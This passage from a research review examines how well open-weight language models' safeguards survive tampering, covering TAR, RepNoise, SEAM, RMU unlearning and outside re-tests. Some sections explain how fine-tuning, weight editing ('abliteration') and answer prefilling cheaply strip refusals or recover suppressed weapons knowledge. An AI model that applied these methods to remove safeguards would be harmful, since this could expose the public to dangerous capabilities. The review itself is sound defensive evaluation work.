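Counting training steps misses attacks that involve no training. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which is about attacks through prompts, argues for counting arithmetic operations because this puts very different attacks on a common scale and includes the computation used by any helper models. The same argument applies to tampering. Counting operations still leaves out data and skill, which are harder to measure. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether needing to obtain training data would hold attackers back much. The forum essay expects the skill barrier to erode as AI agents become able to do the engineering.

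However the effort is measured, an attacker has to remove a safeguard only once. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a study of protections for image models, contrasts attacks that must be repeated for every image with retraining the model, which is done once and produces a version that can be used on any number of images. A converted language model is just as reusable, and its maker can post it online. A $50,000 conversion cost would therefore keep out nearly everyone only until someone paid it and shared the result.

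### Scores that combine safety and capability

A single score can make defences easier to compare, but only if it penalises a defence that achieves safety by ruining the model. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, multiply the two qualities together. Safety is the share of questions on a biological-weapons knowledge test that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They measure both every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and add up the results over its whole course:

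score at step t = safety(t) × capability(t)

tamper resistance integral = ∫₀ᵀ score(t) dt

T is the length of the attack. The published values range from 0.145 to 0.358, so they are effectively averages over the attack.

Dahlgren and Muhamed integrate over the course of an attack because measurements taken only before and after it would miss the difference between a safeguard that lasts 400 steps and one that fails at step 50. They multiply safety by capability at each step, instead of multiplying the two overall averages, so that a model cannot score well by being safe at one time and capable at another. Multiplying the scores penalised a Llama 3 model protected by TAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated attacks. It averaged 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for capability, and came last of the eleven models.

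The integral is less useful for showing whether an attack succeeded. If one model scores 0.5 for the first half of an attack and 0.1 for the second, while another scores 0.3 throughout, both average 0.3, even though the first has collapsed by the end. The integral also favours models that never had much knowledge of biology. The two highest scores went to small models with no special defence, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and the 1.7-billion-weight version of Qwen3, so the ranking reflects both resistance to the attack and how little knowledge there was to recover.

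Small differences in the ranking mean very little, because each test used only 100 questions. The best of the defended models scored 0.321, against 0.316 for the undefended comparison model, a slightly later version of Llama.

Hossain and colleagues report the worst result from any attack that doesn't push the model below the capability floor, because this result is closer to what an attacker cares about. They also report the average over all malicious attacks, as a rough sign of how long an attacker might have to search for one that works.

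### Why claims and outside tests diverge

Papers that introduce defences often report resistance to adversarial fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues say in the March 2026 version of their review that the best defence withstood only several hundred steps when other people tested it. In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper gave a lower figure of a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred.

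The review's comparison mixes steps with examples. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps would use 9,600 examples, which is within the range that the papers claim, so part of the gap may come from the difference in units. TAR allows a cleaner comparison because both figures are in steps. According to Qi and colleagues, its developers claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but Qi and colleagues largely undid the safeguard with attacks of 1,000 steps. The preprint *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) called TAR the first method to withstand its developers' rigorous testing. The abstract of the conference version, by Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

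Much of the difference came from details that look minor. Qi and colleagues also retested RepNoise, an earlier defence by Rosati and others that is meant to turn a model's internal representation of harmful requests into noise. The original test had no randomness, so it gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues varied the order of the training examples and ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range they found, but in some set-ups the most successful run left the model about as harmful as one with no defence, which matters because real attackers can also make repeated attempts.

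Attacks also succeeded more consistently when run with a widely used training program than with the defence developers' own code. The format of the test questions mattered too. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on dangerous biology questions, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues changed the format and read the model's full replies, it scored above 45%, which showed that the model still had knowledge the original test had failed to detect.

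An average across attacks can hide a safeguard's failure. TAR's developers tested it against 28 attacks and reported the mean. Twenty of the attacks were variations on one approach using the same data. Only two used a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, and the developers reported that these broke the defence. Those two attacks made up only a fourteenth of the mean, but an attacker would simply use one of them.

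All of this can happen in good faith, because the developers of a defence have to guess what attackers will try. Casper and colleagues observe that those who train models against simulated attacks have each used only a narrow class of them. An outside tester starts with the finished defence and can look for its weak point. Qi and colleagues, for example, worked out how TAR disrupted an attacker's training and then designed an attack to avoid the disruption. They used only the kinds of attack that each defence was meant to resist, so a harsher threat model does not explain the failures. They acknowledge that both defences may still make an attacker's work harder in some cases.

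### What a fair test needs

A fair test of tamper resistance has to include different kinds of attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that defences built to resist fine-tuning can fail against attacks that involve no training, which an attacker is likely to try first because they take few resources. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also calls resistance to fine-tuning an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources. Casper and colleagues list other changes known to weaken safeguards, including deleting some of the weights, storing weights less precisely and merging two models, but nobody had yet tried these as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models.

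Each attack also needs tuning to the model under test, because a badly tuned attack makes any defence look strong. Hossain and colleagues searched 40 configurations for each pairing of attack and model in their main experiment, and at least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models. They also tuned two of the defences. Defences should be tuned as carefully as attacks, since a sound method can fail because of unsuitable settings. Testers should then repeat the attacks and report the worst outcome.

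The capability floor has to apply to the defence as well as the attack. Hossain and colleagues measure the permitted 10% loss from the model as its developer would release it, so any damage the defence has already done lowers the baseline. Testers would miss that damage unless they also compared the defended model with the original.

People other than the defence's developers should run at least some of the tests. Outsiders have an incentive to report breaks, since a break is publishable, but others can check a reported break by repeating it. A failure to break the defence is harder to interpret, and is informative only if the testers report what they tried and how much computing time they used. They cannot try everything, because each attack has many settings and every run takes computing time. Casper and colleagues note that researchers do not yet know which attacks a thorough test must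 include and which are redundant, so testers with limited computing time have no reliable way to decide what to leave out.

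## Training a model to withstand later fine-tuning

Ordinary safety training shapes how a model behaves at release and doesn't account for the effects of further training. Doing more of it does not help. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, trained a Llama 2 chat model to refuse another 10,000 harmful questions, but fine-tuning attacks still left it at least as harmful as a model without the extra training. Tamper-resistant training instead targets the model's behaviour after an attack. The developer simulates attacks before release and adjusts the weights until the attacks stop working.

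### Self-destructing models

The idea comes from Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, who proposed training a model so that adapting it to a harmful task costs as much as starting from scratch, while it remains useful for other tasks. They expressed the aim as a comparison between two attackers who have the same n training examples and the same budget for trying out variations. One starts from the released model and the other from a network with random weights:

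attacker's advantage = M(best result from the released model) − M(best result from random weights)

M measures how well the resulting model performs the harmful task. An ordinary pretrained model gives the attacker a large advantage because it has already learned most of what the task requires. If the advantage is zero or less, the attacker gains nothing by downloading the model. Henderson and colleagues defined a similar quantity for compute but tested only the version based on data.

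Henderson and colleagues adapted their method from meta-learning, in which researchers look for starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly. They looked instead for starting weights that make one harmful task hard to learn. Training uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The outer loop changes the starting weights so that the attacker gets a worse result, and also trains the model on a task it should still be able to do.

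They tried this on a tiny version of BERT, an early language model suited to classifying text. The model was meant to remain able to identify people's professions from short biographies, while identifying their gender stood in for a harmful task. Attackers who tried 50 fine-tuning variations did about as well starting from random weights as from the defended model, however many examples they had. An older technique, which strips information out of a model without simulating any fine-tuning, did not hinder them. Training against simulated attacks of only 16 steps was enough to protect the model, although the test attacks ran for up to 1,000. This gave some reason to hope that developers could defend against long attacks by training against short ones.

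The experiment covered one task on a very small model. It did not show that users could still adapt the defended model to harmless tasks outside its training. The method also requires the developer to decide in advance which uses are harmful and to collect data on them. Henderson and colleagues warn that collecting such data carries its own risks.

### How TAR works

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, applies the same approach to a chat model with 8 billion weights. As its developers describe it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the process begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, either trained refusals or a first attempt at unlearning. The training program then repeats four steps, hundreds of times when the aim is to suppress dangerous knowledge:

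1. Copy the model and run a simulated fine-tuning attack on the copy, choosing the attack at random from a prepared set.
2. Measure how much of the safeguard has survived in the copy, and calculate which small changes to the copy's weights would strengthen it.
3. Measure how well the original model handles harmless text, and calculate which changes would preserve that ability.
4. Apply both sets of changes to the original model and discard the copy.

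In the fourth step, TAR changes the original model in the way that would repair the attacked copy. This is an approximation, because the changes that would repair the copy are not exactly those that would help the original withstand the attack. To find the exact changes, the program would have to trace the influence of every starting weight through the whole simulated attack, which may not be feasible in a large model.

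In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise:

λ₁ · E[ L_TR(A(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

A is a simulated attack, and A(θ) is the set of weights it produces. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the safeguard still works. E is the average over simulated attacks. The first term scores the model only after an attack, so a safeguard that seems to work at release but fails after fine-tuning scores badly. The second term scores the model as released. Without it, training could succeed by ruining the model. The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts.

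The term that protects ordinary ability has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h(θ, x) − h(θ₀, x)‖² ]

Here x is a piece of harmless text, and L_LM is the usual measure of how badly the model predicts the next word. The second term grows with the square of the difference between the model's internal activations on x, h(θ, x), and those of the model before tamper-resistance training, h(θ₀, x). This penalizes changes in how the model processes harmless text.

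The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had tried to make the attacker's loss as large as possible. When TAR used this approach, the model learned to make the loss soar during the first few steps of a simulated attack, but the attacker then recovered. For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead rewards entropy, so the attacked copy is trained to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all possible next words. With this change, the simulated attacker failed throughout its training. For refusals, TAR uses a loss that rewards the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

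### Representation noising and SEAM

Representation noising, or RepNoise, does not simulate an attack at all. Rosati and colleagues reasoned that ordinary safety training leaves a model's internal representation of harmful material intact, so that an attacker needs only to reconnect it to the output. They tried to destroy the representation itself by minimising:

L = L_stability + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

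L_stability is the model's loss on harmless text, so minimising it preserves ordinary ability. L_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. L_harmful is the loss on harmful answers, and it has a minus sign, so training raises it. Raising it was not enough by itself, because the early layers could still carry the information an attacker needed.

In the original tests, Rosati and colleagues attacked a Llama 2 chat model in six set-ups of varying strength and scored its answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the score of the model defended with RepNoise never exceeded 0.13.

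In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) present SEAM, a method designed to make a successful attack damage the model by linking the harmful task to everything else the model does. They argue that earlier defences make harmful fine-tuning harder but leave the model trainable on harmful data, so a more intense attack still succeeds.

The link depends on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers that gives the direction in which changing the weights would raise a loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_a be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for harmless ones. An attacker who takes a small step of size η against g_a changes the loss on harmless tasks by approximately:

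change in harmless loss ≈ −η (g_a · g_b)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the attack slightly improves the model's ordinary performance. If they point in opposite directions, the product is negative and each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM trains for the second case by minimising:

L = L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · sim(g_a, g_b)

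The last term is the similarity of the two gradients, which ranges from 1 when they point in the same direction to −1 when they point in opposite directions. The unlearning term moves the model further from harmful answers, so an attacker has to take more of the damaging steps. The middle term trains the model to refuse, which Wang and colleagues found also preserved ordinary ability better than training on harmless examples did.

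Wang and colleagues tested five models of 3 to 8 billion weights and report that weak attacks left SEAM models nearly harmless, while strong ones made them unusable. TAR's developers wanted a model that stayed intact and safe under attack, whereas Wang and colleagues accepted one that broke. The formula describes only a small step from the released weights. The gradients can change as an attacker moves further away, and an attacker who does not follow the harmful gradient does not trigger the trap.

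### What TAR's developers reported

TAR's developers measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, where guessing scores 25%. They averaged the results over 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 in each of the other subjects, most of them 500 steps long. The version of the study that Qi and colleagues examined counted 28 attacks. The table compares TAR with RMU, an ordinary unlearning method. The last column gives accuracy on a general knowledge test that excludes subjects close to the dangerous one.

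| Subject | Undefended model | RMU, before / after attacks | TAR, before / after attacks | General knowledge, undefended / TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% / 64.9% | 28.1% / 35.2% | 67.3% / 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% / 46.0% | 28.4% / 27.1% | 68.2% / 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% / 42.2% | 23.6% / 28.6% | 68.2% / 60.7% |

Before any attack, RMU and TAR looked about equally good at hiding the knowledge. After the attacks, the RMU model had recovered most of it and the TAR model very little. However, TAR also reduced general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

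TAR's strong results were on restricting knowledge. It gave only modest protection to refusals, which are what someone making a stripped variant removes. In tests by TAR's own developers, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average after five kinds of fine-tuning attack, compared with 72.5% for the same model with only its ordinary refusal training. The TAR model's conversation quality score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

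They also acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated ones. They thought later work could easily fix this, because they had patched particular weaknesses by adding the missing kind of attack to the training. That is encouraging if attackers have only a few kinds of attack available, but it also means the protection depends on the developer anticipating the right ones.

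### Repeating the original attacks

Qi and colleagues began re-testing TAR with three of the developers' attacks, using the developers' code. In the original results, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had brought accuracy on dangerous biology questions back to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random choices. The best run of each attack exceeded 60% accuracy, close to the undefended model's 70%.

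Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a graduate thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the same inconsistency. TAR made a model harder to tamper with than a model without safeguards, but an attack that failed in one run could succeed in another. A defence that stops four attempts out of five is less valuable here because each attempt is cheap and doesn't expose the attacker to discovery. Qi and colleagues estimate that their attacks on TAR took between about 4 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations each. On the $2.50-an-hour processor from the earlier cost example, each attack would cost between $1.50 and $9, so five would cost less than $50.

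Qi and colleagues also found that some attacks failed because TAR seemed to make the attacker's training unstable in its first few steps, which damaged the model before it could relearn anything. TAR's developers had seen similar behaviour with their earlier loss and had tried to train it away. An attack that stayed stable largely restored the knowledge every time.

The attacker did not need dangerous training data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on material its developers had meant it to remember, its accuracy on the dangerous questions largely returned. A RepNoise model resumed answering harmful questions after training on 100 harmless examples. Harmless data could not have restored the information if either defence had removed it. This matters for the conversion cost because the difficulty of assembling dangerous data is one of the few barriers that cheaper computing does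 not lower.

### Damage to ordinary abilities

The 10-point fall in general knowledge understated what TAR had done to the model. Qi and colleagues gave it a wider set of tests:

| Test | Undefended model | TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
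| Truthful and informative answers | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Harmful requests answered, first set | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, second set | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The model often produced nonsense when it had to write out an answer. The general knowledge test did not detect this because the testers only checked which of four letters the model gave the highest probability. A developer who relied on that test would conclude that the model had lost some knowledge, and would miss that it had almost lost the ability to do arithmetic in words.

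The last two rows concern harmful requests in general, and those results got worse. This version of TAR restricted knowledge of biological weapons, and the training seems to have removed some of the model's original refusals.

The table shows the second version of the TAR model. Its developers found that the training text meant to be harmless included a lot of biology, which had taught the first version to keep some of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. They removed the biology text and trained the second version without it. This version no longer revealed dangerous knowledge when testers changed the format of their questions, but it often gave garbled answers to ordinary questions such as "What is microbiology?" Ordinary biology overlaps heavily with dangerous biology, so the training had suppressed it too.

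### TamperBench

Qi and colleagues had examined two defences closely. Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to compare 21 open-weight models under the same conditions. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and included five versions of Llama 3 with defences that other researchers had added. They ran nine attacks on each model. Two fine-tuned it on harmless data, as an ordinary user might, and six fine-tuned it to give harmful answers. The ninth altered the model's internal activations while it ran. An attack counted only if it lowered the model's general test score by at most 10%.

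The strongest attack on each model raised its harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of family, size or defence. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. For 14 of the 21 models, the most effective attack combined fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round refusals. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain harmful fine-tuning, so an attacker had little need to find the best method.

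TAR did better than the other defences, lowering the worst result from 0.88 for the undefended Llama 3 model to 0.76. However, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general test before anyone attacked it, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Some of TAR's 0.12 gain in safety may reflect the model's loss of ability rather than a stronger safeguard. A model that has become worse at writing specific, convincing answers may get a lower harmfulness score even if it doesn't refuse more often.

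Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion weights, using the settings each defence's developers recommended. TAR reduced average harmfulness across all malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences cut the Llama models' general scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, yet the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. The remaining four hardly changed average harmfulness on the chat models.

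These tests covered models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, far smaller than the largest Llama 3, which has 405 billion. In a preliminary test, larger undefended models were no harder to strip. Under the same kind of fine-tuning attack, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93, both higher than their 8-billion-weight counterparts. This is evidence that ordinary refusals remain fragile as models grow, but a defence such as TAR might still hold up better, or do less damage, in a larger model with more room to keep dangerous and ordinary knowledge apart. TamperBench also tested only whether refusals survived, so its results provide little evidence about methods that aim to leave a model without dangerous knowledge.

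### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM both assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav questioned this assumption in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026). A pretrained model usually already contains the information needed to answer a harmful request, so an attacker may only need to stop it refusing. The paper tests two simple ways of doing this. One is to edit the weights directly to remove refusals, the method behind "abliterated" models. The other is to start the model's answer for it so that it continues instead of declining.

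The attacks raised the defended models' compliance with harmful requests from generally under 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the defence, the model and the set of requests. Direct editing caused most of the increase. It succeeded on 85 to 97% of requests against an 8-billion-weight Llama model with only its ordinary refusals, and on only slightly fewer, 73 to 96%, against SEAM. Editing does not trigger SEAM's trap because it does not follow the gradient that the trap depends on.

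TAR held up better, at 26 to 62%, although its figures are less dependable. On one set of requests it already complied 29% of the time before any attack, and the study gives its result after the attack as 33% in one place and 77% in another. Its resistance again came with a loss of general knowledge, on which it scored 47%, against 68% for the undefended model and 63% for SEAM. Kuo and colleagues trained both defences themselves on the same data, so their versions may differ from those the original developers would have produced.

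The evaluation favours the attacker because it used up to 96 edited copies of a model and counted a request as answered if any copy complied. Someone who wants a single stripped variant cannot so easily rely on many copies. A single edited copy of the SEAM model, chosen in advance, complied with 58% of one set of requests and 84% of another, but only 8% of the third. With ten copies, all three figures were at least 70%. The headline range therefore exaggerates what one edit achieves, but not what an attacker willing to use many copies could achieve.

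*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports a similar result from a separate test. Attacks through prompts and internal activations, again without any training, substantially increased the rate of harmful answers from a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a self-destructive safeguard.

Kuo and colleagues also proposed a fix, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which extends TAR's reasoning to a different attack. During training, the program removes refusals from a temporary copy by direct editing, measures how readily the copy gives harmful answers, and adjusts the original weights to make those answers less likely. On a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, ART cut the success rate of direct editing from 93% to 49%, but it also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

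Their test on the 8-billion-weight Llama model shows how narrow this kind of protection can be:

| Defence | Harmful requests answered after fine-tuning | After direct editing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 77% | 99% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |
| ART | 77% | 65% |
| TAR and ART together | 43% | 67% |

ART alone reduced the success of direct editing by about a third and did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave some protection against both, so a developer can increase resistance by simulating more kinds of attack. But attacks on the combined defence still succeeded on at least 43% of requests, and it was tested only against the two kinds of attack simulated in its training. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a safeguard will remain easy to bypass as long as the harmful knowledge is still in the model.

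### Defences built for weaker attackers

In fairness, some of these methods were not designed to stop an attacker with full control of the weights. Wang and colleagues point out that several earlier defences assumed an attacker using a company's fine-tuning service, who supplies training data but never holds the model. To account for this, Hossain and colleagues designed a weak attack that was short and used almost entirely harmless training data. They adjusted the settings of two defences to resist it, then searched again for the best attack on each defended model.

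The defences helped against the weak attack. Booster, which searches for weights at which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress, lowered the harmfulness score of an attacked Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07 and that of a Llama model from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR lowered another Llama model's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Better settings also reduced the damage to ordinary ability in five cases out of six. But under a full-strength fine-tuning attack, all these defended models scored at least 0.82 for harmfulness.

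The reply is less convincing for TAR and SEAM, whose developers did assume an attacker with complete access to the weights. There is also a little evidence that defences can limit accidental damage. One defence, CRL, trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless requests apart. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, it reduced a Llama model's average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but did almost nothing against malicious attacks.

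For now, these methods are more useful to a company that sells fine-tuning on its own computers than to one that publishes weights. The first company can inspect the training data, limit how long the training runs and test the result before anyone uses it, so it can limit its customers to roughly the weak attacks that the defences withstand. A company that publishes weights cannot impose those limits.

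## Unlearning dangerous knowledge after training

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which costs far less than training a new one on cleaner data. If the knowledge were really gone, someone who only removed the model's refusals would gain little. The best-known method, RMU, lowers scores on tests of dangerous knowledge almost to the level of guessing, but other researchers have repeatedly shown that most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

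### Hidden and removed knowledge

When a model fails to answer a question about a pathogen, it may be refusing to give an answer that its weights contain. The weights may also hold the answer in a form the model can no longer use, or not hold it at all. The replies can look alike in all three cases, but the attacker's task differs. An attacker can uncover hidden knowledge without having any of the dangerous material, but to restore removed knowledge, the attacker must find that material and train the model on it.

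Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact if the final weights would have been no different, apart from chance variation in training, had the answer been 1949. In symbols:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

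Here θ is the weights before unlearning, U(θ) is the weights afterwards, and Y is the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so zero means the weights contain no information about the answer. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Many studies use "unlearning" more loosely. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term, and that a model's failure to answer does not show it has unlearned the facts, which may return when someone rephrases the question or trains the model on something harmless. Some methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene only while the model runs. *K-Bench* (2026) warns that these methods may suppress an answer without changing the underlying knowledge. Like external filters, they offer little protection for an open-weight model.

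### How RMU works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, disrupts the activations at one layer whenever the text is about a dangerous subject. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. The developer collects "forget" texts on the dangerous subject and "retain" texts on ordinary subjects, and keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.
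2. The training program picks a random direction for the activations and keeps to it throughout.
3. On forget texts, the program penalises the model according to how far its activations at the chosen layer are from a fixed point in that direction.
4. On retain texts, it penalises the model according to how far its activations are from those of the frozen copy.
5. It adjusts the weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it to reduce both penalties, and leaves all the other weights as they were.

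Together, the two penalties make up the loss:

L = E‖h(θ, x_f) − c·u‖² + α · E‖h(θ, x_r) − h(θ₀, x_r)‖²

In this formula, x_f is forget text, x_r is retain text, and h gives the activations at the chosen layer. The weights being trained are θ, and those of the frozen copy are θ₀. The random direction is u, and c sets the target's distance along it. The multiplier α sets how much weight training gives to preserving ordinary ability. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) suggests that the method works when c is larger than the usual size of the activations on forget text.

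*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) explains the effect with a model that should forget that a father was a florist and a mother was a game developer. If RMU maps every word about the parents to the same point, the later layers receive identical activations for both. The model then has to give the same answer about both parents or give no answer.

Li and colleagues called the first version of the method CUT. They calculated the direction from the difference between the model's activations when it was told it was a novice in a subject and when it was told it was an expert, rather than choosing one at random. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the random version that later researchers have generally studied.

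### The WMDP test

Li and colleagues measured success with a benchmark they built for the purpose, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Academics and technical consultants wrote its four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, at a cost of more than $200,000. The first version had 4,157 questions, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668 in the public dataset.

The questions are proxies that leave out the most dangerous facts. They cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Li and colleagues checked the proxy against 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. A low score therefore suggests that a model can't supply the dangerous facts, but a model with a high score may still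 be unable to combine them into the steps needed to make a weapon.

The table gives Li and colleagues' results for the first version of the method. Guessing scores 25% on the first three tests.

| Model | Dangerous biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion weights | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% | 7.33 → 7.20 |
| Yi, 34 billion weights | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% | 7.65 → 7.11 |

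General knowledge scores fell only slightly overall, but scores on the neighbouring subjects of introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. Li and colleagues had wanted to keep that knowledge.

Li and colleagues also looked for signs of hidden knowledge. A simple classifier used to read the answers from the model's activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for a prompt that would elicit an answer succeeded within 50 steps on the original Yi model but failed after seven hours on the unlearned one, although they tried only one question in each subject. They were mainly concerned with models that companies run on their own computers, where users can't access the weights. An open-weight model can be attacked more aggressively because users can change the weights, and RMU changes only three layers, so the other layers still hold whatever they held before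 unlearning.

### Recovering knowledge without teaching it

If an attacker fine-tunes an unlearned model on dangerous papers and the model then answers dangerous questions correctly, the training may have recovered knowledge the model still had or taught it that knowledge again. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) ruled out the second explanation by using training examples unrelated to the dangerous questions. They also tried attacks that involve no training.

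The researchers compared three versions of Zephyr. One was the public RMU model, another was trained with negative preference optimisation (NPO) to make particular answers less likely, and the third was trained only to refuse questions on the dangerous subjects. The original model answered 64.4% of the biology questions correctly.

| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the safeguard | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
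| After fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Share of the lost accuracy regained | 92% | 66% | 80% |
| After editing activations, with no training | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

Harmless data was enough to bring back most of the answers, as it was with TAR and RepNoise, so nearly all the knowledge RMU had supposedly removed must still have been in the model. Editing the activations brought back all of it without changing any weights. With a thousand unrelated examples, all three models recovered fully.

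The refusal-trained model had the lowest WMDP score before any attack, even though nobody had tried to remove its knowledge. A low score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model lacks the knowledge or was trained to withhold it, although the test takes the most probable answer letter and ignores any refusal. RMU was also easier to undo than ordinary refusal training. NPO resisted attack best, but it had cut the model's general knowledge score from 58.1% to 52.1%.

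Łucki and colleagues also raised the RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy to 53.9% through prompts alone, by adapting the kind of search that had failed for Li and colleagues. In conversation, however, the model's answers were often wrong and overconfident, so an attack that restores multiple-choice accuracy may not produce a useful assistant.

Deeb and Roger designed a more general test, using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made a model unlearn a set of these facts, retrained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. If unlearning had removed the facts, the model would have to guess the ones left out of retraining. If unlearning had only taught the model to suppress facts of this kind, retraining it on some of them could make it recall the rest too.

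They used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing, and worked mainly with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. They tried RMU, a method that raises the model's loss on the facts, and training on wrong answers. Their measure compares accuracy on the held-back facts:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on knowledge from pretraining, which included historical dates, general knowledge and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Most of the historical dates remained recoverable even when RMU was strong enough to severely damage the model's other knowledge.

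The 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates the attack's success, because guessing doesn't score zero. If the original model gets 70% of four-option questions right, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would then mean an accuracy of about 62%. The attack would still have restored most of the knowledge, since the model would have regained 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

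As a control, Deeb and Roger retrained a model on made-up birthdays it had never seen. It scored at most 31% on the held-back birthdays, so retraining teaches little about facts outside the training set. They also fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then used unlearning methods to remove them. This time the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, though still high for RMU. Researchers who test unlearning on invented facts they have just taught a model may therefore overestimate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining.

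If retraining a model on some of the unlearned facts fails to recover the others, that doesn't prove the others are gone. The unlearning method might have hidden each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some doesn't restore the rest. The test is also hard to apply to skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

### How little fine-tuning it takes

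Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested unlearning more broadly. They applied eight methods to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, saved versions at different stages of unlearning, and added a public TAR model, making 65 models in total. They then tried five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks. The table shows accuracy on dangerous biology questions for five of the unlearning methods, with the last column calculated from the rounded scores.

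| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Lost accuracy regained by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | – |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 100% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% |

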